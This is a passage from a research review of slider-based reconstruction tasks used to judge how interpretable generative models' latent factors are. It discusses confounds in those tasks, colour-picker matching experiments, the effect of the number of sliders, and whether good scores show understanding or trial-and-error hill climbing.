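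The results don't show that an interpretable model stays usable as it grows, because the semi-supervised model's extra sliders added almost nothing to what it could draw. Its reconstruction error was 20.8 with five factors and 20.7 with ten, while the autoencoder's fell from 15.5 to 7.2. Participants in the think-aloud study noticed the difference, and gave four of the semi-supervised model's ten sliders labels such as "nothing", "ignore" or "x". The penalty on total correlation had left these sliders with little effect, which made them easy to ignore. The comparison therefore shows that people coped with some idle sliders, but not how they would cope with ten meaningful ones.

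### Whether people could name the factors

The think-aloud study gives the best evidence of what participants thought the controls did, which we can't learn from scores alone. Its participants were three undergraduate and seven graduate students in computer science. Each used the autoencoder, the beta-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model in random order. Half had the five-factor versions and half had the ten-factor versions. They worked on each model for seven questions or ten minutes, and typed a label beside any control they thought they understood.

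The five students entered 4 of a possible 25 labels for the autoencoder's five factors, 16 of 25 for the beta-TCVAE, and 25 of 30 for the semi-supervised model, which had the digit control as well as its five sliders.

Students also agreed more on the labels for some controls than for others. Four students called the digit control "number", "digit" or "class". All five described one slider of the semi-supervised model as a rotation or a skew. In the ten-factor version, all five named one slider "thick" or "thickness". Another slider of the five-factor version received the labels "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus", which seem to describe different things. On the beta-TCVAE, several labels were sequences of digits, such as "3-5-6" and "6-7". These students had noticed that the slider turned one digit into another, so the factor mixed the identity of the digit with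 its style.

This is good evidence that some controls have effects that different people see in the same way. Students who only felt that they understood a control would have had little reason to choose the same word. But the sample is tiny, and the researchers themselves decided which labels counted as consistent. People who agree on a word also may not be able to predict how far to move the slider.

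The students' comments followed the same order. None of the ten found the autoencoder comprehensible, and one said that "the dials didn't have any discernible meaning". Eight found the beta-TCVAE more comprehensible than the autoencoder, and nine found the semi-supervised model more comprehensible than the beta-TCVAE. Some understanding was hard to put into words. One student felt able to physically follow what certain controls did, but compared it to a game in which "there's not an agreed upon word for it". Another could describe the beta-TCVAE's controls but worried that the description might be wrong. No student claimed to understand even the semi-supervised model completely.

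Ross and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they had understood what many of the factors meant. With five factors, the semi-supervised model averaged 3.6 and the autoencoder 1.4. With ten factors, the semi-supervised model fell to 2.4, below the middle of the scale, while crowdworkers' completion rate for it stayed above 0.7. A high completion rate therefore coexisted with fairly low confidence about what the controls meant, though the rating and the completion rate come from different people, and the idle sliders may have lowered the rating because they had no meaning to understand.

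### The digit buttons

The semi-supervised model may have led on MNIST because it had buttons for choosing the digit, which the autoencoder, the VAE and the beta-TCVAE lacked.

The buttons matter because most questions require changing the digit. The program draws the starting image and the target independently, and the ten digits are about equally common, so the two images show different digits in roughly nine questions out of ten. Changing the digit is probably the hardest part of such a question. A participant using the semi-supervised model can do it with one click after learning which button is which, but the beta-TCVAE's sliders change the digit and its style together, so the participant has to work out how to combine them. All ten students in the think-aloud study mentioned the digit control in some way, and one explained that the model was easier because it "let you choose the number".

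The semi-supervised model also had an advantage because it was trained with human-assigned digit labels for every image, which the other methods did not have. Its result therefore cannot show that a method can find interpretable factors in unlabelled data, which was the project's practical aim.

How damaging this is depends on the claim. The buttons don't undermine the claim that the task responds to differences in interpretability. A control that selects the digit and leaves the style alone makes a model easier to understand, and the task should reflect that. But Ross and colleagues also concluded that methods which improve disentanglement on artificial data improve interpretability on real data. The relevant comparison for that conclusion is between the autoencoder and the beta-TCVAE, which both lacked buttons and labels. The difference between them, 0.38 against 0.62, is sizeable but falls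 well short of the corrected threshold.

Two findings suggest that the buttons were not the only thing that mattered. Eight of the ten students said that the semi-supervised model's sliders were at least partly understandable too. InfoGAN also had buttons, which it had learned to associate with digits imperfectly and without labels, yet people completed only 51% of its questions. But InfoGAN differs from the other models in so many ways that we can't tell from its score how much a reliable digit control helps.

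A direct test would use only questions in which the start and the target show the same digit. The buttons would then be of no use, so any remaining lead over the beta-TCVAE would have to come from the sliders. The original data contain too few such questions, only about ten of the 105 for each model. A second test would add the same labelled digit control to a plain autoencoder. If its completion rate rose to about 0.7, the control would explain most of the lead.

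### Later uses of the task

No study published between 2022 and 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between models, so the ranking still depends on one research group's networks and participants. Other researchers have reused the task, but mostly to study something else.

The closest follow-up is *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), in which 138 people used sliders to reconstruct realistic faces generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN. The study varied the number and design of the sliders but not the model, so its results bear on the interface and can't confirm that the task ranks models correctly. It also removed the running score, because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had relied on it without paying attention to what the sliders did. People decided for themselves when they had finished or wanted to give up. The images they gave up on were much further from the target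 than those they marked as done, as measured by a face recognition program. A reconstruction test can therefore work on realistic images without a running score or a fixed threshold.

*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to comparing sets of factors. Fifteen university students tried to reproduce six pictures of wild animals with each of two interfaces to the same StyleGAN2 model. One was based on GANSlider and had eight sliders, which followed the directions of greatest variation across the model's whole latent space. In the new one, students first picked a neighbourhood of similar images and then moved along the directions of greatest variation within it. The final images were about equally close to their targets, but the new interface took more time and more interactions.

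Both interfaces used the same underlying generator, but the new one changed the layout as well as the factors, replacing the sliders with grids of pictures. The study therefore can't show whether one set of controls is easier to understand than the other, because the layout could also account for any difference. The students found it somewhat unclear in both interfaces which features the controls changed. Several also asked for a percentage showing how similar their image was to the target, which Dang and colleagues had removed.

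Others have used reconstruction to teach people what a model's factors do. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) describes the Identikit Game, developed by Metta and colleagues, in which players adjust the factors of a VAE to turn a starting image into a target. The game shows the two most relevant factors as a grid of images. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024), a review, describes the reconstruction task as one option for judging learned representations and repeats the advice to combine it with other methods on real-world data.

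## How much of the score comes from the interface and the number of controls?

Ross and colleagues changed the model and kept the screen nearly the same, so they could attribute differences in scores to the models. Other researchers have varied the screen, or changed only what the controls did. These experiments began in the 1980s with a much simpler task, matching a colour using three controls.

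### Matching a colour with three numbers

A colour picker is a simple generative model that turns three numbers into a patch of colour. In a matching experiment, the participant sees a target patch beside an adjustable one and moves the controls until the two look the same. Researchers can change what the three numbers mean without changing which colours are possible, just as the diagonal sliders did for pictures in the drawing program.

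Two common sets of colour controls are RGB and HSV. RGB controls set the amounts of red, green and blue light. HSV controls set the hue (position on the colour circle), saturation (vividness) and value (roughly, brightness). If each amount of light runs from 0 to 1, the value is the largest of the three amounts, and the saturation is the difference between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest.

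Some color changes are easier in RGB and others are easier in HSV. Take an orange with red 1, green 0.5 and blue 0. Halving its brightness takes one HSV control but two RGB controls, because red has to drop to 0.5 and green to 0.25. But turning the blue (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) into the pink (0.8, 0.4, 0.6) takes only the red control in RGB. In HSV it takes all three controls, because the hue goes from 210° to 330°, the saturation from 0.67 to 0.5 and the value from 0.6 to 0.8.

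*An Experimental Comparison of RGB, YIQ, LAB, HSV, and Opponent Color Models* (Schwarz, Cowan and Beatty, 1987) tested the common belief among programmers that HSV was easier for people to use. Participants matched five colours six times each, using a graphics tablet in one of two ways and one of five colour models, each of which described a colour with three numbers. Matches took 78 seconds on average with RGB and 94 with HSV, but the HSV matches were more accurate. The most accurate model was LAB, which has one axis for lightness and two for the contrasts between red and green and between yellow and blue. When people used the tablet in the same way, changing only what the three numbers meant, from LAB to RGB, raised the average error from about 5 units to 9.5, measured in a colour space designed to make equal distances look equally large.

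People also improved with practice on every colour model except RGB, so a longer or shorter experiment might have ranked the models differently.

### Showing what each slider does

Douglas and Kirkpatrick (1996), in *Do Color Models Really Make a Difference?*, suspected that these differences came partly from the screen, which had shown only the two patches of colour. Participants couldn't see where they were in each control's range, and the colour stopped changing when they reached the end. They also couldn't see what a control would do next, which is hard to learn by trial because the effect depends on the current colour. The saturation control, for example, changes the amount of red in a reddish colour but the amount of blue in a bluish one.

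Forty-eight students with little experience of working with colour took part, in four groups of 12. Two groups used RGB sliders and two used HSV sliders. Within each pair, one group had plain grey sliders with an arrow marking the current position. The other group's sliders also showed, at every point, the colour the patch would take if the participant moved the arrow there. Nobody explained the colour models, and the sliders had no labels. After ten minutes of practice, everyone matched the same 30 colours, with up to three minutes for each.

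In *The Effect of Feedback on a Color Selection Interface*, Douglas and Kirkpatrick (1996) report that the average error was 8.23 units with plain sliders and 6.07 with sliders that showed their effects, a reduction of 26%. People didn't achieve the extra accuracy by working longer, since the average time also fell slightly, from 60.9 to 54.8 seconds, although this difference was not significant.

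The experiment found no significant difference in time or accuracy between RGB and HSV, but it could reliably detect only large differences. By the paper's calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 19.5 seconds, a third of the average time. If the true difference had been 16 seconds, as in the 1987 experiment, it would have been missed about one time in three. The result therefore counts against the belief that HSV is far easier to use, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally easy.

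Douglas and Kirkpatrick also wanted to know whether people used the colour model to plan their moves. They counted each adjustment of a slider, from pressing the mouse button to releasing it, as one move, and checked whether it left the colour closer to the target. Only a little more than half did. They took this as a sign of hill climbing, since someone who could predict the effect of a slider should move closer most of the time.

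They called this measure crude, and it probably underrates people who used HSV. Every match began from grey, which has zero saturation, so the hue slider had no visible effect at first. A participant who understood the controls might well have set the correct hue before raising the saturation, and her first move would not have brought the colour any closer to the target.

People's individual matches varied widely. For one purple target, a participant with plain HSV sliders moved each slider once, made a small correction and finished in nine seconds with an error of 0.4 units. Another participant, whose RGB sliders displayed their effects, clicked back and forth for the full three minutes and ended 47 units away. After comparing the records of four people matching one colour, Douglas and Kirkpatrick proposed that the extra display mostly helps people with partial knowledge, who can get near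 the target but can't finish the match. Four people are too few to test this idea.

With the coloured sliders, a participant can look along a slider for the colour she wants without having to remember or work out what the slider does. Her lower error is therefore weak evidence that she understands the colour model better.

Wells (1994), in *A Comparison of Interactive Color Specification Systems for Human-Computer Interfaces*, found a similar pattern with 83 students. The experiment crossed three colour models with three types of slider and two backgrounds. "Dynamic" sliders did best on almost every measure, followed by "static" and then plain ones. People worked more slowly but more accurately on a grey background than on a coloured one, so parts of the screen unrelated to the controls can also affect a score.

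### Time limits, boundaries and instructions

The time allowed for each match can determine whether a difference between models appears. *An intuitive color-selection tool* (Henry, Westland and Cheung, 2006) compared RGB sliders with cyan, magenta and yellow (CMY) sliders that behaved like paints. Setting all three sliders to the maximum gives white in RGB and black in CMY. People had limited time for each match, and they did better with the CMY sliders.

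*The role of gamut, intuition and engagement in colour management* (Henry and Westland, 2020) reports this comparison with two time limits. The two sets of unlabelled sliders looked identical. The table gives the average error in a newer unit of colour difference.

| Time per colour | People | RGB error | CMY error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 6 | 2.16 | 2.01 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 10.68 | 5.69 |

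With two minutes per colour, everyone made good matches with both the RGB and the CMY sliders. With 30 seconds, nine of the ten participants did better with CMY. Two people who did very badly with RGB inflate its average, but the medians still differ considerably, at 9.2 for RGB and 5.8 for CMY. In another experiment with a 30-second limit, 16 textile and fashion students worked in four groups of four, and every group did worse on average with RGB than with CMY.

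Henry and Westland attribute the advantage to experience with paint, which most people mix as children. If so, the CMY sliders are more interpretable in the sense that matters here, because they match concepts people already have. But the two sets of sliders also differed in how much a given movement changed the colour. The RGB sliders set the light directly. The CMY program used a formula for pigments, K/S = (1 − R)²/(2R), where R is the share of light that a surface reflects at one wavelength. It added the K/S values of the three pigments in proportion to the slider settings and converted the sum back into a colour. Equal movements of a CMY slider therefore don't produce equal changes in colour, so part of the advantage might come from the sliders' sensitivity rather than their match to familiar concepts.

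A generous time limit can hide a difference between models, because people eventually succeed with controls they find awkward. A very short limit could also hide it, by making everyone fail. Ross and colleagues let participants skip a question after 30 or 45 seconds, and the completion rates depend on that choice. If participants had been required to try for two minutes before skipping, they might have solved more of the autoencoder's questions.

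The edges of the range also matter. In *The Effect of Perceptual Optimization on Color Space Navigability*, Canham, MacKenzie and colleagues compared HSV with HCI, which has similar controls for hue, chroma (similar to saturation) and intensity. Changing the hue in HSV also shifts how bright and vivid a colour looks. This happens much less in HCI, so in the terms used for generative models, HCI is less entangled. Its routes to the ten targets were also shorter in principle, averaging 213 units of colour difference compared with 283 for HSV.

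Yet the 22 participants were faster with HSV (41.3 seconds per match) than with HCI (46.7 seconds), and accuracy did not differ significantly. This is probably because the colours a monitor can display fill a regular shape in HSV but a jagged one in HCI. Participants hit the boundary of that shape, where the colour may stop changing, about 1.5 times per match in HCI and 0.5 times in HSV. Canham and colleagues did not vary the boundary's shape separately, so this explanation is an inference. The result suggests that controls with cleaner meanings can score worse if some combinations of settings are unavailable.

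Canham and colleagues' participants worked faster than those of Douglas and Kirkpatrick, averaging 44.0 seconds, but made larger errors, averaging 13.2 of the older units. The instructions may explain this. Douglas and Kirkpatrick told people to continue until it became extremely difficult to get any closer, while Canham and colleagues asked for a quick but comfortable pace and encouraged people to move on if a fine adjustment was taking too long. Their trackball may also have been too coarse for fine adjustments. Because the experiments differ in so many ways, an average time or error from one can't serve as a benchmark for another.

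### The cost of an extra slider

Colour pickers have three controls, while generative models often have many more. In the study of StyleGAN2 faces described earlier, Dang and colleagues tested the effect of adding controls. Each of the 138 participants reconstructed faces with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, once with plain sliders and once with "filmstrip" sliders. A filmstrip slider shows five small previews of the face at different slider positions. Moving one slider updated the previews on all of them.

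Each slider controlled one direction of variation in the model's internal descriptions of faces. A participant with one slider controlled the direction of greatest variation, a participant with two controlled the top two, and so on. Each question began with a random face and every slider in the middle. The program made the target by shifting every slider by a random amount, so a perfect solution always existed.

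| Measure | Effect of each added slider | Effect of previews |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (drags or clicks on a slider) | +19% | −17%, with a wider gap as sliders are added |
| Switches from one slider to another | +27% | smaller increase per added slider |
| Time to finish | +22.5 seconds | no significant change |
| Odds of finishing rather than skipping | −30% | no significant change |

Except in the last row, these estimates leave out questions that participants skipped. Participants skipped questions with more sliders more often, so the estimates probably understate how hard those questions were.

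The figure of 19% comes from a statistical model in which each slider multiplies the number of actions by the same factor, so nine extra sliders would multiply it by about 4.8. However, Dang and colleagues describe the growth with plain sliders as roughly linear, with each slider adding a similar number of actions. The percentage is a fair summary between one and ten sliders, but it isn't a reliable guide to 20 or 50.

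Some of the increase would occur even if participants understood every slider perfectly. The program shifted every slider, so a question with ten sliders needs at least ten actions, while a question with one slider needs only one. The target face also tends to be further from the starting face when more sliders are shifted. To isolate the difficulty of finding the right sliders, a study could always shift the same three sliders and vary how many others are on the screen.

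This may explain why the semi-supervised model's idle extra sliders lowered completion rates so little on handwritten digits. On the faces, however, every slider started in the wrong position. The number of controls people have to set probably matters more than the total number on the screen.

The order of the questions also complicates the estimate. Within each set of seven, the number of sliders always rose from 1 to 10. Dang and colleagues chose this order because their pilot study had shown that many sliders could be very difficult, and they wanted people to have any benefit of practice by the time they reached the hardest questions. Any such benefit would make the estimate understate how much each extra slider hurts performance, while tiredness or boredom during the 45 minutes would make it overstate the effect. A random order would have separated these effects from the number of sliders.

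With plain sliders, participants usually tried the sliders one by one from the top of the screen. Their early moves tended to take them away from the target because they were still learning what the sliders did. With previews, they chose sliders in a more varied order and overshot the right position less often, but they finished no faster, and their final images were not significantly closer to the target.

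Looking at up to 50 preview images takes time, which may have cancelled out the benefit of needing fewer actions. The computer also took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update all the previews, and about a tenth of participants commented on its performance. Faster hardware might have revealed a benefit. Dang and colleagues recommend that applications for end users show no more than three to five sliders at once, partly based on participants' ratings. They note that researchers exploring a model may need controls for many more dimensions.

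This seems to conflict with the colour experiments, where showing the sliders' effects improved accuracy. One possible reason is that a colour slider shows all its effects at once in a continuous range, whereas five small faces show large changes better than fine adjustments. Participants matching faces also had no running score, so having to judge for themselves when two faces matched may also have limited their accuracy with either kind of slider.

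### Local controls and distances that mislead

LatentGandr, the alternative to GANSlider described earlier, computes separate controls for each neighbourhood of similar images. A control can then capture how lions differ from one another, for example, rather than how all wild animals differ.

Li and colleagues first checked this idea without users. Six local directions described the model's images more accurately than eight global ones. But this advantage did not lead to closer matches when the 15 students used the tools, and LatentGandr was slower. Each student saw a demonstration and practised with both tools on pictures of cats or dogs. They then used the tools in random order, with no time limit. Li and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

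The students' comments suggest that the tools suited different stages of the task. Many found LatentGandr easier at the start, when they could choose a neighbourhood that already resembled the target. They found the GANSlider version harder at first but more intuitive for fine adjustments. A single distance measured at the end of a question combines both stages, so a tool's advantage in one could cancel out its disadvantage in the other.

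The measured distance was also an unreliable guide to how similar the images looked. In several cases, an image made with LatentGandr looked closer to the target than the one made with GANSlider but had a larger measured distance. Li and colleagues measured distance in StyleGAN2's style space, so they compared the internal numbers behind two images and not the images themselves. Two settings can be far apart and still produce similar outputs, as with the phase of a sine wave. However, Li and colleagues judged for themselves that the LatentGandr images looked closer, and independent raters who didn't know which tool had produced each image would have made this more convincing.

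The controls also limited how closely students could match a target, however well they understood the model. The targets were random outputs of a model with a 512-dimensional latent space, but each tool offered eight directions at a time. Eight directions generally can't reproduce such a target exactly, and the best reachable image may be closer to the target with one tool than with the other. Computing that image for each target would show how much of the final distance comes from the controls.

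### An interactive map and a static one

Vanbrabant and colleagues compared two displays for a different purpose, which was to help people understand an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category. All 16 participants had a background in computer science. The static display was a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar pictures near each other. The interactive display used a VAE, so participants could also generate new pictures between the existing ones. They could use a slider to turn one picture gradually into another and watch the classifier's output change.

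In one task, participants had to work out how an image would have to change for the classifier to put it in a different category. Average scores rose from 63% with the static map to 90% with the interactive one (p < 0.05). The true gain could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 52 percentage points. According to the researchers' own analysis, the study was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably.

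Scores did not differ significantly between the displays on two other tasks, drawing the boundary between two categories and ranking pairs of categories by similarity. On the similarity task, the choice of pictures had a clearer effect than the display did. The median score was 0.75 for pictures of clothing and 0.375 for handwritten digits, whichever display people used.

The interactive display helped most on the task whose answer it could show almost directly, much as the coloured sliders showed people where to find a colour. Vanbrabant and colleagues also built the two displays from different information, using the classifier's output for the t-SNE map and the VAE's codes for the interactive map. The gain may come from the interaction, the codes or both. Nobody had to reconstruct a target, so the study is only indirectly relevant to reconstruction tests. It does show that a display can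 improve performance on one question about a model and leave performance on the others unchanged.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Researchers comparing models need to use the same screen for each one, including any previews, labels and running score. The screen should also respond equally fast for every model. A large network may redraw its output more slowly than a small one, and participants could mistake the delay for a slider that does nothing.

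The number of controls is harder to equalise. The simplest solution is to use the same number of factors for every model, as Ross and colleagues did with five on the artificial datasets. When models have different numbers of factors, researchers can at least report how many controls each question requires people to change and how far the starting output is from the target. A slider's range can also make a control hard to use, even if its meaning is obvious. If the range runs from the smallest to the largest value in the data, one unusual example can stretch it until most of the useful settings lie within a small part of the slider.

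Instructions, practice time and time limits should also be the same for every model. A pilot study should check that the time limit isn't so long that everyone succeeds or so short that everyone fails.

Testing two models on the same screen can still favour one of them. For example, previews might help people more with entangled sliders, whose effects are hard to predict, than with sliders they already understand. Adding previews would then narrow the gap between the two models. Dang and colleagues suggest varying both the screen and the degree of disentanglement in one experiment, which would test this directly. If the models ranked in the same order on two quite different screens, researchers could be more confident that the ranking reflects the models.

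By these standards, the comparisons on dSprites and Sinelines are fairly clean, since every model had five sliders and the same screen. The comparison on handwritten digits is less clean because two of the models had buttons for choosing the digit. A button can jump straight to a digit, while a slider has to pass through everything in between, so these two models differed from the rest in their interface as well as in what they had learned.

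## Does a good score show understanding or only trial and error?

Two models with the same sliders, previews and time limit can still differ in how easily people can match a target without understanding the model. Trial and error alone could therefore explain Ross and colleagues' results. Suppose everyone hill climbs on every model, adjusting one slider at a time and keeping only the changes that improve the match. If this reaches the target faster on the ground-truth model than on the autoencoder, completion rates will differ even though nobody has learned what any slider means.

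### What participants said they did

Participants in the think-aloud studies described hill climbing, mostly on models they found hard. One student matched the Sinelines ground-truth model slider by slider, but on the autoencoder switched to tweaking the controls and checking that the agreement percentage rose. A student working on the digits described the method as "watch one slider and look at the alignment number" until it peaks. Another looked for meaning in the autoencoder's controls, found none, and reluctantly turned to "finicking with the dials".

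Nobody thought this was efficient, but one student found it less mentally demanding than trying to work out the controls, and thought it would leave enough attention to hold a conversation. With the semi-supervised model, by contrast, students said they knew which control to pick and which way to move it.

These people said they climbed when they didn't understand a model and planned when they did, which contradicts the idea that everyone always climbs. But these accounts come from 13 students thinking aloud for a researcher, while the completion rates come from crowdworkers with nobody listening. Ross and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged with a visualisation while thinking aloud but could easily ignore it in practice. The crowdworkers may therefore have climbed more than the students.

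### How overlapping controls slow a climber down

A very small model shows why climbing can be easier on some models than on others. A program draws a single dot, which two sliders move. The "level" slider moves the dot to the right. The "slanted" slider moves it to the right and upwards, at 26° to the horizontal.

In general, let the output be x = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the slider settings and the columns a₁ and a₂ of the matrix A are the directions in which the sliders move the output. Both columns have length 1, and r is the cosine of the angle between them. If e₁ and e₂ are the remaining errors in the two settings, the squared distance to the target is

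D = ‖e₁a₁ + e₂a₂‖² = e₁² + 2r e₁e₂ + e₂².

A climber adjusts z₁ alone until D stops falling. The derivative 2e₁ + 2r e₂ is zero at that point, so e₁ = −r e₂. She then adjusts z₂ alone and, by the same reasoning, stops when its error is −r e₁ = r²e₂. One pass through both controls therefore multiplies the error in z₂ by r².

| Cosine r | Angle between effects | Error left in second control after one pass | Passes to get below 10% |
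|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 11 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 98% | 115 |

The dot's sliders have r = 0.9. Suppose the level slider is already correct and the slanted slider has to go up by 10. Someone who understands the sliders makes that one move. A climber who starts with the level slider moves it up by 9, because this brings the dot closer. She then moves the slanted slider up by only 1.9, because the match gets worse beyond that, and it is still 8.1 short. In the next pass she lowers the level slider to about 7.3 above where it started and raises the slanted one to about 3.4, and so on.

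If the controls had perpendicular effects, the same climber would finish in one pass. A person who understands nothing can therefore do much better on a model whose controls have separate effects, which is usually the model that researchers call disentangled.

For a task that ends at a threshold, the table overstates the penalty. One pass with the dot's sliders cuts the distance to the target from 10 to 3.9, although the slanted slider has moved only a fifth of the way it needs to go. When controls have similar effects, errors in one largely compensate for errors in the other. The question would end here under a loose threshold but take many more passes under a strict one.

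However, controls with clear meanings aren't always easy to climb. The slope and intercept of a line are about as interpretable as controls can be. With 64 evenly spaced points and t running from 0 to 10, the slope slider pivots the line around its left end. The effects of slope and intercept then have a cosine of 0.86, and a climber needs eight passes to get below 10%. If t runs from −5 to 5 instead, the line pivots around its middle, the cosine is zero, and one pass is enough. So the ground-truth model for Sinelines may not have been easy to climb, particularly since its frequency and phase controls interact in more complicated ways and participants saw a percentage, not a squared distance.

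### Changing the meaning but not the climb

The same mathematics suggests a fair comparison between the two diagonal sliders described earlier and a pair that moves the dot horizontally and vertically. Both pairs are perpendicular, so a hill climber needs one pass with either. If the targets lie in a round cloud around the starting point, she also moves the sliders equally far on average. The pairs then differ only in what the sliders mean, so if people do better with "across" and "up" than with the two diagonals, hill climbing can't be the reason.

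This works only if the controls affect the output equally strongly. Suppose two controls have perpendicular effects, but one changes the output three times as much as the other. Mixing them half and half gives new controls whose effects have a cosine of −0.8, and a climber then needs six passes. Researchers would have to rescale the controls before mixing them.

The distance measure can also spoil the comparison. On dSprites, the score stays at 0% until the shapes overlap. If a 14-pixel square has to move 20 pixels right and 20 pixels up, no position of the horizontal slider makes the shapes overlap, so a climber who starts with that slider gets no guidance. A diagonal slider takes the square straight to the target, so the climber does better with it, even though most people would find it harder to name. A study of this kind should therefore use the squared distance between positions, or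 check by simulation that climbing is equally easy with both sets of controls.

### A smaller range of outputs to search

Ross and colleagues themselves raised the objection that people might also do better on a model because it can produce only a limited variety of images. Someone who moves the sliders at random is more likely to match a target when all the outputs resemble one another. On the digits, the autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the models with five factors and the beta-TCVAE had the highest, so the autoencoder could probably produce the widest variety of images.

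The effect grows quickly with the number of controls. Suppose a match requires each of five sliders to be within 10% of the slider's width from its correct position, in either direction. A random setting then has roughly a 0.2⁵ chance of matching, or 1 in 3,125. If another model's outputs vary half as much along every slider, the same output tolerance allows each slider to be off by up to 20% of its width, and the chance rises to 0.4⁵, about 1 in 98.

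A narrow range improves error AUC too. Halving all the differences between outputs divides the squared error by four, so a participant who does nothing accumulates error at a quarter of the rate.

### How far the replies go

Sinelines is Ross and colleagues' best counterexample to the idea that a model scores well because its range of outputs is limited. The ground-truth model reproduces every curve in the data exactly, so its reconstruction error is 0.0, compared with 0.6 for the autoencoder and 3.3 for the VAE. It still had the highest completion rate.

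This reply is good but not conclusive, because reconstruction error measures only how well a model reproduces the data. An autoencoder may also have many slider settings that produce curves unlike any in the dataset, and participants have to search through those too. The autoencoder could then have a larger space to search even though it reproduces the data slightly less well. Researchers could measure this directly by choosing random slider settings for each model and computing how much the outputs differ.

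The reply doesn't apply to dSprites, where the ground-truth decoder had the highest reconstruction error (8.9), followed by the VAE (8.1) and the autoencoder (6.5). Completion rates followed the order that the range explanation predicts. The gaps in reconstruction error are modest and seem unlikely to account for such a large difference in completion rates, but they aren't evidence against the explanation either.

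Ross and colleagues point out that people did better on the digits with the semi-supervised model than with the beta-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised model had a lower reconstruction error. The difference in error AUC is reasonably clear (p is about 0.015 by a t-test on the published means and standard deviations), but the difference in completion rate could easily be chance. The semi-supervised model also had the digit buttons, so someone using trial and error could click all ten, keep the best match and then adjust the sliders. The better scores with this model are evidence against the range explanation, but they are little help in judging whether people understood the sliders.

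None of these comparisons addresses climbing, since a model can draw everything in the data and still be easy to climb. Ross and colleagues' case against climbing rests mainly on how people worked. Those who felt they understood a model could set its controls in a single pass, while those who didn't went through them repeatedly. The two-control calculation weakens this evidence, because a climber also needs only one pass when the controls have perpendicular effects. To distinguish understanding from climbing, we would need to know whether people knew the direction and distance before they moved, and the only evidence of that is the students' own statements.

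### Improvement from question to question

Ross and colleagues also checked whether people got better with practice. They compared scores on the first two and last two of the five questions for the artificial datasets, and on the first three and last three of the seven questions for the digits. Scores improved most consistently on the ground-truth and semi-supervised models. Scores on the autoencoder sometimes got worse, which the researchers attribute to people giving up.

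This is the best evidence against pure hill climbing. Someone who only hill climbs and remembers nothing from earlier questions would do equally well on every question, apart from luck with the targets, so people who improve must have carried something over. That is unlikely to be just familiarity with the sliders, which should have helped on the autoencoder too.

The difference in improvement would be more convincing if the autoencoder's scores had stayed level. People seem to have become discouraged, so the difference partly reflects motivation. Two questions at each end is also a very small sample, and the published graph of the digit results has no error bars.

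Dang and colleagues concluded from their study of faces that previews mainly gave people "interaction knowledge", meaning that they learned to use the sliders effectively without necessarily being able to explain them. People with this knowledge no longer rely on blind trial and error, even if they can't say what the sliders mean.

Psychologists have studied this gap for decades by asking people to adjust the inputs of small simulated systems to bring the outputs to a goal. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared how well people performed such a task with what they could report in a written questionnaire afterwards. Some studies of this kind have found that people who controlled the system better answered fewer questions correctly. One explanation is that good controllers see less of the system because they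 spend their time near the goal. The same could happen with sliders, since someone who matches every target quickly has little chance to see what the far end of each slider does.

Good control may not even require unspoken knowledge. In *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, Beckmann and Goode (2017) describe "ad hoc control", a strategy in which people repeat an action that brought the system closer to the goal and compensate for one that took it further away. They note that this can give acceptable results without any knowledge of the system. When they analysed the performance of 294 students on four systems, the largest number of influences on any single output looked like a promising indicator of how complex a system was to control. In a disentangled model that number is one. This fits the finding that people do better with disentangled models, whether they do so through understanding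 or through trial and error.

How much the difference between understanding and trial and error matters depends on the purpose. Being able to operate the sliders is enough for someone editing a portrait, but not for a medical researcher looking for insight.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Several changes to the task would help distinguish understanding from trial and error. Researchers have tried some of them, but apparently never to test whether a difference between generative models comes from understanding.

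| Test | What it would add | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated climber | The score that a model allows without any understanding | In studies of search tools |
| Hidden distance | Scores from people who can't follow the number | Yes, in two comparisons of interfaces |
| Limited number of moves | Less room for trial and error | In problem-solving tests |
| Full setting before any feedback | No climbing on the scored target | In problem-solving tests |
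| Direction of the first move | What people know before they see a result | Only in related forms |
| New kinds of target | Whether knowledge extends beyond practised cases | Only as improvement over questions |

The cheapest test is a simulated climber, because it needs no participants. A program receives the same starting outputs, targets, distance and threshold as people did. It moves one slider until the score stops improving, goes on to the next, tries every button in turn, and repeats this until it reaches the threshold or uses up a fixed amount of slider movement. Without that limit, the program might eventually solve almost everything.

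If this program solved about 15% of the autoencoder's questions on dSprites and 75% of the ground-truth model's, people's scores would not be evidence that they understood either model. If it did equally well on both models, climbing couldn't explain the gap between people's scores on the two. A result in between would show how much of the gap climbing leaves unexplained.

Researchers should simulate more than one kind of climber, because people search in different ways. Sweeping a slider from end to end and returning to the best position takes about 1.75 slider widths from a random start, or 8.75 for five sliders. Participants moved the sliders only 6.2 widths per question on the dSprites ground-truth model, so the average participant can't have searched that thoroughly. But participants could still have searched by turning back as soon as the score dropped, which takes far less movement.

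Simulated users are already common in related work. *GimmBO* (2026) describes a tool that helps people blend add-ons for an image model, 30 in one example, by saying which results they prefer. Its evaluation used both simulated and real users, and compared the tool with baselines that search along one line at a time. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) applies a similar idea to tasks such as adjusting the colours of a photograph. A program picks a two-dimensional slice of the possible settings, and the user chooses the best image in it. Both tools are meant to help people find good settings for parameters they may not understand, and a test of interpretability has to rule out this kind of success. For text-to-image models, the corresponding baseline is to rewrite the prompt without looking at the result.

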